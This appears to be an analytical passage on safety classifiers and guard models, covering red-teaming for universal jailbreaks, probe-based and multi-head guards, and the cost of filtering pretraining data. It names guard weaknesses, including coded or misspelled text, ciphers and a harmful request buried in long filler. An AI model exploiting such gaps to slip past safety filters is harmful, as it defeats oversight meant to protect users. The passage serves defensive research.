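An older approach changes the units that the classifier reads. The model that Google introduced for its Perspective API in 2022 reads characters instead of tokens, so "p1neapple" differs from "pineapple" in only one of nine units. But a page of 600 words has around 3,300 characters and perhaps 800 tokens, so the model has about four times as many units to process unless it first compresses them.

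Character-based classifiers can help only when the disguise leaves most of the characters in place. In the study of TikTok and Bluesky posts, Firoozfar and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers, one on words and one on short character sequences. Both were 68% accurate on posts found with search terms that hadn't appeared in their training data. Most of the coded posts in that dataset didn't use altered spelling, so character sequences could offer little advantage.

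### Testing against people who keep trying

Anthropic tests its classifiers with red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, because a fixed set of transformations can't test a classifier against someone who adapts after each failure. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), red-teamers spent thousands of hours looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that unlock answers to many forbidden questions.

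An automatic grader scored these attempts by checking whether each answer covered a minimum number of topics from a list of those a good answer should cover, so a fluent answer about the wrong subject would fail. The grader also considered whether the answer used the key terms correctly and gave concrete steps.

Outside groups also attacked versions of the successor system. The acknowledgments of *Constitutional Classifiers++* list the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the research organization FAR.AI. The successor system includes probes that read a model's internal activity. A probe on the main model could in principle use anything that model has already decoded, which a separate small classifier can't.

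The SingGuard Team's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a related design that puts many small classifiers on top of one guard model. The guard, from Ant Group, is for AI agents and was tested in 133 languages. The team trains the classifiers on the guard's internal representation of a text and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Checking a text takes about 50 milliseconds, and going from 5 to 50,000 classifiers added only 9 milliseconds.

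With this design, developers who discover a new disguise could train one more head instead of retraining the whole guard. But a head can use only what the underlying model represents. If the model can't decode a cipher, a new head might learn to recognize that text is encoded but couldn't recover its meaning. A classification head can also perform worse than a guard that writes its verdict as a word. Oblakov and colleagues trained both versions of their guard, and the macro-F1 was 82% with the head and 90% with the written verdict.

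### Which methods are cheap enough for a training corpus

None of these studies filtered a pretraining corpus, but it is possible to estimate the cost. A language model uses about two operations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on it. If a classifier with n parameters reads every token that a model with N parameters trains on once, then

filtering cost / training cost = 2n / 6N = n / 3N.

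| Classifier | Share of training cost, 6.9-billion-parameter model | Share of training cost, 100-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-type, 0.1 billion parameters | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Small guard, 0.6 billion | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Large guard, 8 billion | 39% | 2.7% |

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number in use. Filtering would take more compute than this estimate, because the classifier also has to read the pages that developers then discard. Almost any developer could still afford a small classifier, and those doing the biggest training runs might be able to afford a large guard.

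Training on disguised examples doesn't increase the compute needed for filtering, because the classifier stays the same size. The training also takes little compute. HiveTraceGuard-Pro took about five and a half hours on a single GPU. Covering more languages doesn't add to filtering compute either if a small classifier can learn them, though the smallest PolyGuard did worse than the larger ones on disguised or misspelled text. A developer could instead train a separate small classifier for each major language, as the HerBERT result suggests, and use language identification to choose between them.

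Running a large model with a taxonomy in its prompt on every page is far too expensive. Developers could instead use the model to label a sample of pages and train a small classifier on the labels, but much of the benefit might be lost. The simple classifiers that Firoozfar and colleagues trained on about 1,600 posts were 68% accurate on unfamiliar search terms, while the large models with the new taxonomy were 83–84% accurate on the same dataset. A small classifier can learn the codes in its examples but may not recognize new ones.

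False positives are likely to be a bigger obstacle than computation. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of harmless requests in a larger sample of plain Russian. At that rate, a filter would flag 16 million of every billion harmless pages. The rate may not carry over to other text. The guard flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies in a small set that the team had kept out of development. It also flagged twice as many harmless requests after they were rewritten in informal language, so a filter trained this way could add to the existing over-removal of dialects.

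Web pages can also be much longer than the chat messages that guard models are trained on. In one trial, HiveTraceGuard-Pro labeled a harmful request safe when it was buried in about 80,000 tokens of filler. Developers would need to split long pages into passages and score each one.
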